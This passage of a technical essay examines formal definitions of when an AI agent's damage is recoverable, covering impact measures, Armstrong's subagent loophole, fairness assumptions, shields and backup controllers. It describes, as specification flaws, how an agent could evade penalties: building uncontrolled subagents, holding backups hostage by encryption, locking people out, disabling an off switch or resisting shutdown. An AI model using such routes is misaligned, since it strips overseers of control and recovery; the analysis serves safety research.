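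The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo the rescue later. However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues address this with rollouts, which continue both the actual state and the baseline state with the agent doing nothing, then compare the two futures. Relative reachability and attainable utility with this baseline passed all three tests.

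The same comparison works for the safe set alone, with the loss defined as Pmax(s′) − Pmax(s), or zero if that is negative. If the data service would have stayed safe without the agent, Pmax(s′) is 1 and the loss from the damage is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The loss is this small even though the agent has just broken the service, because the agent could repair it.

Measuring the reachability of every state also takes much more computation than measuring that of one safe set. Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states and use a perfect simulator for the baseline, and they say the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds. They also point out that doing nothing is sometimes a strange baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Likewise, if an agent has made itself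 indispensable, almost anything it does compares well with stopping.

### Keeping one way back and ruining the rest

Suppose that in the backup example the agent deletes the backups before the person chooses. This removes Restore, leaving only Ask and Wait. The best policy never used Restore, so the value is still 0.99, but now only the agent can recover the service. If the agent does nothing, the person has no chance of recovery, whereas before the deletion they could get a 0.9 chance.

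This follows from the definition, because the maximum depends only on the best policy and doesn't change as long as that policy is left intact. Taking the maximum also means assuming that the agent cooperates whenever the best policy requires it. An agent could exploit this with or without intending to. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks quickly and penalises it only when the maximum falls, the penalty doesn't discourage it from deleting backups that take up space.

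Comparing only the safe set's reachability with a baseline does not penalize deleting the backups, because Pmax is 0.99 with or without them. Relative reachability does penalize the deletion, because it covers all states. Suppose there are six states: damaged with backups, damaged without them, after Restore, after Ask, service safe and data lost. If the deletion is permanent, it makes "damaged with backups" and "after Restore" unreachable, when both were previously reachable with certainty. The other four are as reachable as before, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/6, or one third.

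The agent can avoid that penalty too. Suppose it encrypts the backups and keeps the key, as criminals do with ransomware. It can decrypt them at any time, so a policy exists that reaches each of the original states with the original probability. The relative reachability penalty is therefore zero without discounting, and small with discounting because decryption adds a step. But without the agent's help, a person can't use the backups to restore the service.

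One of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments shows a similar weakness, although no one set out to defeat the measure. The agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses let it disable the switch, probably because a running agent can reach more than the baseline agent, which has been switched off, so there is no loss to penalise. With most versions that penalised any difference, the agent left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues note that these versions also make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

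### The subagent argument

Stuart Armstrong found a more general way for an agent to get around such measures. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he considers penalties that depend on what the agent itself could achieve under its best policy, and asks what happens if the agent builds a second agent.

His example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent earns its reward when any robot first steps on the blue one. Pressing the red button stands for something the agent should not become more able to do. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could press it, and the value from d squares away is γ^d. The agent starts eight squares away, so the value to compare with under the inaction baseline is γ^8.

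The first penalty to consider applies only to gains in ability. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent itself has to take a winding corridor, which needs 28 turns. But it can assemble a subagent from robot parts lying next to it and send that down the short corridor in nine turns, which saves time if the assembly takes fewer than 19. At one point the subagent is a single move from the red button. This incurs no penalty, because the penalty depends on what the original agent could do, and the original agent is still eight squares away.

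For this to work, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent took orders, the agent could tell it to press the red button, which would make the agent's best policy much faster and bring the penalty back. The subagent can't press the button on its own either, because the agent's best policy would then be to wait for it. This weakens the rule from one against being able to press the button to one against pressing it.

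The agent must also finish building the subagent without incurring a penalty, so it programs the subagent before giving it legs. The subagent is programmed to do nothing until it sees that the agent is not trying to press the red button, and then to act freely within the weaker rule. The penalty is calculated as if the agent were trying to press the button. The subagent would keep still in that case, so the calculated value doesn't change. In fact the agent never tries to press the button, so the subagent starts acting.

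The subagent can escape even the weaker rule under the stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts. Whenever the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, so the penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent can therefore do nothing indefinitely while the subagent acts without restriction. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and the agent can avoid that too by programming the subagent to stay still for its first two turns. Rollouts in which the agent does nothing restore some of the restriction. Since the agent really is doing nothing, the subagent can't tell the imagined future from the real one, and Armstrong treats this case as equivalent to the inaction baseline.

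Penalties on losing ability are harder to avoid. Suppose the agent must give up its own legs so that the subagent can move. The agent can then no longer walk to the red button. It is penalized for this unless the subagent obeys its orders, because the penalty depends only on whether the agent could still get the button pressed.

This is why Armstrong concludes that, under the inaction baseline, subagents mostly neutralise attainable utility but not relative reachability. Attainable utility is meant to keep the agent from gaining power, but a subagent outside its control can gain that power instead. Relative reachability is meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, and this requirement still applies if the agent builds a subagent.

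This second result is less reassuring about recovery than it sounds, because relative reachability doesn't measure whether people can still recover anything without the agent. Relative reachability survives because the agent has to remain able to undo what it did. An obedient subagent that is never ordered to undo anything fully meets that requirement, and so does an agent that holds the key to encrypted backups.

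Armstrong's trick also works in the backup example. Suppose the agent starts a second program that destroys the data unless the agent carries out its repair. If the person chooses Restore, the chance of recovery is now zero. Asking and repairing still gives a 0.99 chance, so the maximum over policies is still 0.99.

Armstrong doubts that counting the subagent's abilities as part of the agent's can work in general, because it requires a way to recognise a subagent and to say what it could have done. The agent might set a boulder rolling instead. Physics determines the boulder's path just as a program determines the subagent's, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. The agent could also evade the penalty without a second machine. If it can lock its own steering so that it cannot turn while walking, it can go past the red button without ever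 becoming able to press it. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can evade any penalty on what it could do in future.

Armstrong worked out the details only for very small worlds with one auxiliary goal. With many goals, the subagent would have to keep many values steady at once, but he thinks such a subagent can probably be built for attainable utility. He expects the extra constraints to matter less as agents become more capable, partly because the subagent only has to bring the penalty below what the agent would otherwise incur.

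### Turner's reply

The loophole exists because the auxiliary goals differ from the agent's real goal, so the agent can become much better at its real goal while its measured abilities stay the same. Alexander Turner, one of the three inventors of attainable utility, responded by proposing a penalty that uses the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal and applies only to increases in the agent's ability to achieve it. A subagent that kept this ability low would then hinder the agent's real goal, so the agent would seem to have no reason to build one.

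Armstrong answered that careful timing defeats this version too. The agent programs the subagent so that, if it is finished on schedule, it restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the goal. If it is finished a turn late, it pursues the goal at once. At each turn, continuing to build and pausing lead to the same future reward, so building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero. Turner largely agreed. He still expected a better design to solve the problem, as had happened with earlier objections, but he accepted that this one had survived all his improvements, which suggested it was harder than the others.

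Turner's revision might have fixed the loophole without solving the recovery problem. It limits how much more capable the agent becomes at its own task. Deleting the backups need not make the agent better at that task, and the calculation does not include what people have lost.

A commenter on Armstrong's post came closer to this when he said the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people. He thought that measures for complex environments would have to account for who is responsible for what. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and arguing that simple measures already scale well. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) provides some evidence that they scale. It applied attainable utility to large random environments based on Conway's Game of Life, and with a single randomly generated auxiliary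 reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. But it didn't test an agent that tries to get around the measure, which is the kind Armstrong's argument is about.

More recent work addresses the creation of new agents directly. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalises an agent for creating other agents that are not corrigible, or whose own creations would not be. It assumes that the actions that create such agents are already known, though Armstrong thought identifying them was the hardest step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps a version of attainable utility based on the agent's beliefs, but only as one of five goals in strict order of priority. It bounds the probability of a safety violation even for agents that create copies of themselves, provided that they learn each goal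 accurately enough and plan well. Preserving people's access to the off switch is a separate goal, so it does not depend on how much the agent itself could undo.

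## Recoverable only if every policy recovers

Every-policy recoverability is the strictest of the four readings, because a state s counts as recoverable only if Pmin(s), the probability of recovering from s under the worst policy, meets the threshold.

In the backup example, the worst the agent can do after Restore is interfere, which gives 0.6. After Ask, the worst it can do is nothing, which gives 0. The person can also wait, which gives 0 too. The minimum is therefore 0, so the damaged service is unrecoverable at every threshold above zero. This would be true even if the agent always stood aside after Restore and carried out repairs after Ask, because the person could still wait and lose the data.

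### What a pass proves

If a state does pass, the result doesn't depend on anyone's skill, attention or goodwill. The service comes back with at least the threshold probability even if the operator is asleep and the agent is hostile. A developer can also replace the agent with a newer model without redoing the proof, as long as the new model can't do anything the old one couldn't.

Adding an action to the model cannot raise the minimum, so a modeller can include every far-fetched blunder and attack. If the state still passes, none of them prevents recovery. The dangerous mistake is leaving out a harmful action that somebody can take, whereas on the some-policy reading it was leaving out a possible repair.

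The minimum is no harder to compute than the maximum, since value iteration works as well with the worst action as with the best. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, adds that the states whose minimum is exactly 0 or 1 can be found without arithmetic, by searching the model's graph.

Few ordinary repairs pass this test, because somebody has to start them. A mechanism passes only if it starts by itself and no available action can stop it. Suppose an automatic reset runs whenever the service would otherwise lose its data, and restores the service with probability 0.9 whatever happened before.

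| Choices | Recovery without the reset | Recovery with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Restore, agent stands aside | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Restore, agent interferes | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Ask, agent repairs | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Ask, agent does nothing | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.9 |

The minimum rises from 0 to 0.9, and the service passes. But if either the person or the agent can switch the reset off, the minimum is 0 again. The reset also needs a backup that survives the damage, and PocketOS's newer backups didn't survive.

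### Systems that recover whatever happens

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have designed systems that pass this kind of test. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, considered a network of machines that can each see only their neighbours. A rule for the whole network defines which of its states are legitimate. When several machines can move, a "daemon" picks which one moves next. The network is self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever the daemon picks.

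His first solution arranges N + 1 machines in a ring. Each stores a number from 0 to K − 1, with K greater than N, and compares it with the number of the machine on its left. Machine 0 can move when the two numbers are equal, by adding one to its own and going back to 0 after K − 1. Any other machine can move when the numbers differ, by copying the number on its left. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine can move.

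Suppose three machines hold 0, 1 and 2, with K = 3. Machines 1 and 2 can both move, so the state is not legitimate. If the daemon picks machine 1, the numbers become 0, 0, 2 and only machine 2 can move. If it picks machine 2, they become 0, 1, 1 and only machine 1 can move. The ring recovers in one move either way, and no machine has to detect that anything went wrong. According to Dijkstra, a system of two computers sharing resources was using this solution within weeks of its discovery.

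The daemon's choices correspond to a policy. Self-stabilisation therefore means that, in a model without chance, the network recovers from every starting state under every policy and then stays legitimate.

In *The Theory of Weak Stabilization*, Gouda calls a system weakly stabilising if at least one execution from each state reaches a legitimate state, even if not every execution does. He argues for this weaker property because it survives delays, which every real implementation adds. In his example, two binary variables u and v copy each other whenever they differ, so a single copy makes them agree. He then adds a delay by having the system read v through a third variable that may be out of date. Now u can copy the old value of v, the third variable can update, and v can copy u, after which the sequence can repeat with the values swapped. The three variables may therefore never all agree.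 The system is no longer self-stabilising, but it is still weakly stabilising, because a different order of moves would bring them into agreement.

This is a reason to distrust the weaker property as a recovery requirement. It still holds with the delay only because it never ruled out the unlucky order. The backup example has the same weakness, since the option to wait lowers the minimum to 0 but leaves the maximum at 0.99.

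Some tasks have a weakly stabilising solution but no self-stabilising one. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) shows this for electing a leader among identical machines that use no randomness. Suppose four machines are in a row, with the outer two in the same state as each other and the inner two likewise. If all the machines that can move always do so at once, each pair stays identical and no leader emerges. Yet a simple algorithm can always succeed if the timing is right. It narrows the choice to the middle two machines, which each hold a yes-or-no value and can flip it while the values are equal, so the tie breaks if only one of them flips.

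Devismes and colleagues describe the daemon, which they call the scheduler, as an adversary under self-stabilisation and a friend under weak stabilisation. Letting it produce more executions makes weak stabilisation easier and self-stabilisation harder. If the machines' moves involve no chance and every machine that can move must do so at each step, only one execution is possible from each state, so the two properties coincide.

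### Assuming that nobody waits for ever

Most systems fail this test if they allow waiting, because one possible policy is to wait for ever. Program verification has long had the same problem. Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) give the example of a loop that can either do nothing or stop on each pass, so it may never stop. A fairness assumption deals with this by excluding policies that ignore an available action for ever. One strong version requires that, if a choice comes up infinitely often, the policy takes each available action infinitely often.

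Katoen explains that such assumptions can raise the minimum probability of reaching a set of states but don't change the maximum, as long as some policy satisfies them. In the coin example, a fair policy must eventually pick *c*, so the minimum probability of heads rises from zero to one half.

Fairness makes no difference in the backup example because no choice comes up more than once. To make fairness matter, we can change the example so that some failures lead back to the damaged state with the data intact.

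| What leads back to the damaged state | Minimum over fair policies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Waiting | 0 |
| Waiting, and requests that the agent ignores | 0.6 |
| Every failure | 1 |

Without fairness, the minimum is 0 in every row. With fairness, it stays at 0 in the second row because the person can stop waiting and ask an agent that does nothing, which still loses the data. In the third row, somebody must eventually restore or repair the service, but the agent can interfere with the restore, so the minimum rises only to 0.6, which is below the threshold. Fairness guarantees that people and agents will eventually act, but not that they will act well. It is enough by itself only in the last row, where no mistake is permanent.

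Whether fairness is a reasonable assumption depends on who is choosing. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) give the example of Bob, who keeps calling Alice. Each time, she can answer or do something else. The fairness notions they survey imply that she will eventually answer, but she may not want to talk to him. They consider it unwarranted to assume fairness by default, but justified in exceptional cases, such as a protocol that keeps resending messages over an unreliable channel.

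That distinction also applies to recovery. A network connection that fails now and then will probably let a restore through eventually, but an AI agent that benefits from the damage can keep ignoring requests for repair. The same problem arises with people. Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2021), in *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards*, model a drone whose human operator can keep it circling one place in search of a better image. They exclude circling for ever as unfair. This assumption makes the mission end in the model, but it doesn't prevent a real operator from circling for ever.

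For an automatic reset, a weaker assumption can be enough, which van Glabbeek and Höfner call justness. Once a group of components is ready to take a step, at least one of them will eventually take part in some step. In their example, Alice and Bob's endless phone calls in London can't stop a woman in Paris from eating her croissant. Likewise, an agent can't stop a reset that runs on its own hardware, but if the reset needs the agent to release a file first, the agent can hold it up forever by taking other steps.

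Even where fairness is a reasonable assumption, it sets no time limit. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger point out that the standard definition excludes only endless postponement, and they propose requiring that each run have some bound on the delay, even if the bound is unknown. The standard assumption doesn't help when a recovery requirement has a deadline, because a policy can make the worst choices until the deadline and behave fairly afterwards, so the minimum is unchanged.

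The word "fair" also has several meanings. Devismes and colleagues describe a ring of six machines with two tokens, where recovery means getting down to one token. If the tokens start on opposite sides and take turns moving, they never meet. This satisfies the usual definition of strong fairness because every machine keeps getting its turn. Gouda's stricter definition requires that if a state comes up infinitely often, every transition out of it also occurs infinitely often, so one token must sometimes move twice in a row and the tokens eventually meet. *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (2024) traces an error in earlier work to a similar gap between definitions, where a run that repeats one pattern forever can count as fair even though a random scheduler would produce it with probability zero.

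### Why random choice succeeds

Gouda proves that, under his strict version of fairness, every weakly stabilising system with finitely many states is self-stabilising. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that, in a finite system, this kind of fairness guarantees that a run reaches a goal if and only if the goal stays reachable from every state the system can get to. Assuming this fairness therefore removes most of the difference between requiring every policy to recover and requiring only some policy to. A proof that relies on it shows that a way back always exists, but assumes that someone takes it.

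Choosing actions uniformly at random has the same effect. Suppose the system can get to n states, and from each of them some sequence of actions and chance outcomes leads to the safe set. The shortest such route visits no state twice, so it has fewer than n steps. Let a be the largest number of actions available in any state and q the smallest positive transition probability. A uniformly random policy takes each step of the route with probability at least q/a, so from any of these states it completes the route with probability at least ε = (q/a)^n. As with the finite-memory policies earlier, the chance of failing through k consecutive stretches of n steps is at most (1 − ε)^k, so the policy reaches the safe set with probability 1.

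*Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) contains a machine-checked proof of a similar result for Markov chains. Castro and colleagues test whether a game ends against every fair opponent by checking only whether it ends against an opponent that picks its moves uniformly at random.

Recovery with probability 1 can still take a very long time. If recovery takes ten correct moves in a row, with ten actions to choose from each time, and any mistake sends the system back to the beginning, random choice needs about eleven billion moves on average. The result fails if some damage is permanent. In the backup example, choosing uniformly at random at every point recovers the service with probability only 0.415, because the system can never leave the "data lost" state.

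More importantly, random choice is only one policy, and the agent in the earlier loop can still work for ever. The guarantee covers every policy only if the randomness is built into the system, where nobody can override it. Devismes and colleagues do this for networks whose machines all act at once. Before moving, each machine tosses a coin and moves only if the coin lands heads, which breaks the symmetry that kept the network from recovering. When recovery depends on a person pressing Restore, no built-in mechanism like this ensures that they will.

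### Raising the minimum by removing choices

Suppose we remove every option in the backup example except Restore, and leave the agent nothing to do afterwards but stand aside. Only one policy remains, and it recovers the service with probability 0.9. The minimum probability of recovery rises from 0 to 0.9, so the state counts as recoverable at the threshold of 0.85. But people can no longer decide anything. They can't wait while they check whether the backup is sound, and they can't ask for the repair that would have worked with probability 0.99.

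This follows from the definition, because removing an action can never lower the minimum over policies as long as each state keeps at least one action, and it raises the minimum whenever every worst policy used the removed action. If training penalises an agent for causing states with a low minimum, the agent can reduce the penalty by locking people out of the console and starting the restore itself. This reading therefore gives the agent a reason to take away people's options, whereas the some-policy reading only failed to give it a reason to preserve them.

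A developer should sometimes remove choices. For example, revoking the agent's access so that it can't interfere with a restore is ordinary containment. But an MDP doesn't record who makes each choice, so restricting the people the agent is supposed to serve can raise the minimum just as restricting the agent can.

A modeller can get the same result by leaving options out of the model. Without waiting, interference and the agent's option to do nothing, two policies remain, with values 0.9 and 0.99. The minimum is 0.9 and the verifier's proof is valid, but in the real system the person can still wait and the agent can still interfere.

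A fairness assumption can do this less obviously. The modeller can draw waiting and ignored requests as loops that leave the data intact, then exclude endless looping as unfair. If the modeller also leaves out interference, the minimum is again 0.9. Each step looks like a routine simplification, but together they remove the behaviour that the every-policy reading was supposed to cover.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner distinguish two uses of fairness. When fairness is part of a specification, the system's builder must ensure that only fair runs occur. When it is an assumption in a proof, the proof guarantees nothing about a system that behaves unfairly. A reviewer can therefore ask, for each policy the modeller has excluded, what in the real system prevents it. For example, if the modeller has excluded policies that wait more than an hour to start a restore, a timer that starts one after an hour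 would prevent them, but the modeller's belief that nobody would wait that long would not.

### Protecting people's options separately

One reply is to keep the every-policy reading and add a second requirement that people keep certain options. The specification could list Restore, Ask and Wait and forbid the agent from removing any of them. This rules out the lockout, because closing the console would break the second requirement no matter how much it raised the minimum.

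But in the original example the two requirements conflict. If people keep the option to wait, and waiting loses the data, some policy loses the data and the minimum is 0. Both requirements can be met only if the consequences change, as they do with the automatic reset. People then keep all three options and the worst outcome is still 0.9. Combining them works well where such a reset is possible, and it gives developers a reason to make mistakes harmless rather than impossible.

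Requiring every policy to recover doesn't work when people need the option to refuse recovery. They may want to stop a reset because the backup contains the fault that caused the damage, or because restoring it would overwrite new records. If they can stop it and leave the service as it is, some policy never reaches the safe set, and the minimum is 0. A specification that rules this out removes a decision that may matter more than the data.

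The second requirement also has to cover what the options achieve. An agent could leave the Restore button in place but corrupt the backups it uses. All three options would still be on the screen, and the minimum would stay at 0.9 because the automatic reset runs from its own copy. Taking the minimum over only the agent's choices avoids the conflict, because leaving people the option to wait or refuse then doesn't count against the state.

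## Recoverable under the agent's own policy

The some-policy and every-policy readings both search over policies, one for the best and one for the worst. Own-policy recoverability involves no search. It uses the policy α that the agent actually has, together with a policy h for the people involved:

s is recoverable if and only if Pr_s^(α,h)(F safe) ≥ p

Since α and h fix every choice, a model checker can evaluate P≥p[F safe] on the induced Markov chain.

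The agent's policy doesn't settle the value alone, because the person moves first. If the agent stands aside after Restore and repairs after Ask, the chance of recovery is still 0 if the person waits and 0.99 if they ask. So h has to come from somewhere, and here it is the prediction from the set-up (Restore 0.2, Ask 0.7, Wait 0.1). The value is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.873

which is above 0.85, so the damaged service is recoverable. With a different agent it might not be, even though the damage and the person are the same.

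| Agent after Restore | Agent after Ask | Value | Recoverable at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands aside | Repairs | 0.873 | yes |
| Interferes | Repairs | 0.813 | no |
| Stands aside | Does nothing | 0.18 | no |
| Interferes | Does nothing | 0.12 | no |

The value is an average over what the person does, so interfering with an action people rarely choose lowers it only slightly. An agent that interferes with one restore in three still passes, with a value of 0.853, although a person who chooses Restore then succeeds only 80% of the time. The same agent would fail if it ignored even one repair request in twenty, because people request repairs so often. These margins would change if people chose either action more or less often.

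### Checking the policy that will run

The main argument for this reading is that it describes what the deployed system will do. If the model and the prediction of the person are right, an operator who has to decide whether to warn customers tonight can use 0.873 as a forecast. The other two figures are little help for that decision, because 0.99 is calculated as if everyone acts perfectly and 0 as if everyone acts as badly as possible.

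A developer can compute whether a state is recoverable under the agent's own policy without understanding how the agent works inside. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this for language models. The tool turns a state into a prompt, converts the model's reply into an action, and adds to a Markov chain only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this until no new states appear, then passes the chain to the model checker Storm. In one task, the model drives a taxi that has to reach a gas station before its fuel runs out. The method does not depend on the neural network's size or architecture, which limit most other ways of verifying neural networks.

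The result holds only for the combination of language model, prompt wording and reply-reading rule that the tool checked. Gross and colleagues also fix the random seed, so the same prompt always gets the same reply, and they cover only memoryless policies. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS acts on a long transcript, so a chain for it would need a state for every possible history. The work is a useful proof of concept, but the tasks were very small, and the language models tested, which were small enough to run on a local machine, generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

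### Policies that recover after every error

A specification can also require this kind of recovery throughout a deployment, and Baier and colleagues worked out how to find policies that provide it. Their MDPs have error states, repair states and operational states. Time spent in an error or repair state has a cost, and time spent in an operational state earns a payoff. A policy σ is resilient, for a cost budget R and a threshold ℘, if two conditions hold after every history w that ends in an error state s:

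Pr_s^(σ↑w)(F≤R operational) ≥ ℘

Pr_s^(σ↑w)(F operational) = 1

Here σ↑w is the residual scheduler, the continuation of σ after w. The policy has to recover within the budget with the threshold probability, and it has to recover eventually with certainty. The conditions apply after every history, so quick repairs after some errors can't make up for slow repairs after others.

Payoffs matter in their example from the first section, where a repair attempt works half the time, the budget allows two attempts and the threshold is 4/5. The repair attempt is the risky action, and when it works, the service earns 1 per step. Each time, the policy can instead take a cautious action, which always restores the service but in a form that earns nothing.

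| Policy | Long-run payoff | Chance of recovery within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0 | 1 |
| Always risky | 1 | 3/4 |
| Risky with probability 2/√5 (about 0.894) at every attempt | 0.809 | 4/5 |
| Risky with probability 4/5 at the second attempt and always at the others | 0.9 | 4/5 |

Training for payoff alone would favour the policy that earns 1, and that policy isn't resilient. Under the some-policy reading, the error state would still be recoverable with certainty, because the cautious action is always available.

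The policies in the last two rows are resilient, and both recover in time with probability exactly 4/5. The last one achieves the highest payoff of any resilient policy by taking all the risk the threshold allows. A developer who maximises payoff subject to a threshold should therefore expect the policy's probability of recovering in time to only just meet that threshold. The policy in the last row also needs randomness and a memory of what the repair has cost so far.

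Baier and colleagues find the best resilient policy by adding a counter to each state for the cost since the last error, then solving a series of linear programs. This takes polynomial time if the budget is written in unary, with one stroke for each unit of cost. If the budget is written in binary, the algorithm is exponential, since a budget of a million takes only 20 digits to write but needs about a million counter values. They prove that even deciding whether a resilient policy exists is PSPACE-hard when the budget is in binary, so a fast method for large budgets is very unlikely. A modeller can often keep the budget small by counting in hours instead of milliseconds.

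### Naming a backup controller

Engineers often can't analyse the agent's policy well enough to compute its value, so they name a second, simpler policy and require recovery under that one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic design, which has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The design was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running.

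In this design, "recoverable" means recoverable by the safe controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of admissible states that the system never leaves once the safe controller takes over. The monitor has to switch to that controller while the system is still inside the set, so engineers usually add a margin for how far the system can move in one time step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one such backup controller, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by performing a predefined roll and pull.

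The safe fallback controller doesn't have to do the main controller's job. For physical systems run by a learned controller, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the fallback be simple, verified and able to maintain or restore safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces even the advance verification with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16s despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

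*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) defines recoverability precisely for robots. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, brings the robot within N steps to a set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely, without passing through an unsafe state. Before the learned policy acts, the algorithm computes the state that would follow and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulation succeeds, the robot takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy.

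This keeps the robot safe forever if it starts in the set of states where the backup policy can hold it. At each step, either the next state has passed the check, or the backup policy continues a recovery that passed the check earlier. For example, a running robot can keep running as long as the backup policy could still bring it safely to a stop, and it can speed up again once the check passes.

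A better backup policy makes more states count as recoverable, even though the physics is unchanged. Bastani notes that if the backup policy can do nothing but hold the robot still, only states in which it is already at rest are recoverable, so the robot never moves. The value under a named backup policy can never exceed Pmax, so a state that passes the test is proven recoverable under some policy, but a state may fail just because the backup policy is poor.

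Bastani assumes the robot's dynamics are known and deterministic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the dynamics from data and allow for random disturbances. They call a state ε-recoverable if one step of the learned policy followed by the backup policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The risks at each step add up, so limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps allows a risk of one in 100,000 per step. Their proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, but it requires a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is known to keep the system safe.

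A check like Bastani's could have blocked the deletion at PocketOS. If the backup policy was to restore the newest copy, a simulation of the deletion would have shown that copy disappearing along with the live data, but only if the model included the fact that both were on the same volume. Otherwise, the simulated restore would have succeeded and the deletion would have gone ahead.

An agent can also learn its backup policy. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method from the first section, which trains a separate policy for getting back, and tested it on simulated robots. The return policy takes over when Q(s, a), an estimate of how well it would do after action a in state s, falls below a set minimum. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q(s, a) is the estimated probability of getting back.

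In a small gridworld, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 reduced outside resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the robot needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many outside resets as standard training to reach the same reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible once their own return policy has failed to get back from it a set number of times, because it is hard to find out whether any policy could. An unskilled robot therefore gives up on many states that a better one could leave. Their estimate of how well the return policy will do can also be too high for states the robot has never visited, so they train several estimates and compare them. The most cautious version stops the task policy if any one estimate falls below a threshold.

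### When nobody knows the agent's policy

A shield, such as Bastani's algorithm, blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. It can judge each action separately if harm must never occur. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent's own policy matters again when some risk is allowed.

In their example, the system moves with equal probability to one of two states. Each state offers a harmless action and an action that always ends badly, and the allowed risk is one half. A policy may therefore take the bad action in one of the states but not in both. If the agent picks the bad action in the first state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Allowing the action would let through a policy that picks the bad action in both states and always fails, while blocking it would interfere with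 a policy that picks it only in the first state and meets the requirement. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone.

They offer shields built on either worst-case or best-case assumptions about unobserved choices. Only the worst-case assumption gives a full safety guarantee rather than a limited one, but in their experiments that shield permitted only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for risk would. They also construct less restrictive safe shields step by step from recorded histories.

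*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because under mild assumptions its shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. But its agent has to commit in advance. The agent has a budget, which is the probability of failure it may still incur, and with each action it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these may not exceed the present budget. In the example, the agent starts with one half and can assign 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, or the reverse. The shield then holds it to that choice. The method also allows for uncertain transition probabilities by requiring the bound to hold for the worst case in a set learned from data.

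*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler shield that depends only on the present state and does not account for risks the agent has already taken. The agent may therefore reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds, and the shield then allows only actions close to the safest one available.

In the backup example, a threshold of 0.85 allows a risk of 0.15. If the agent stands aside and repairs, the risk is 0.127, of which 0.1 comes from the person waiting. That leaves only 0.023 for misconduct by the agent, and interfering with one restore in three adds 0.02.

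### A reason to keep the agent running

If somebody switches the agent off, it no longer carries out repairs, and the value falls to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18

and the damaged service no longer counts as recoverable, although the service and its backups haven't changed. A specification that penalises states with a low own-policy value therefore makes switching the agent off look like a harmful act. If training applies that penalty to an agent that can influence whether it stays on, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Developers who have to meet the specification get a similar incentive, and they get it just after the agent has done damage, when they have the best reason to switch it off.

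One answer is to require that the threshold be met both under the agent's actual policy and with the agent off. The damaged service then fails the requirement, even though Restore would still work nine times out of ten. This failure is a fair warning, because most people are predicted to ask the agent for help, and they will get none if it is off.

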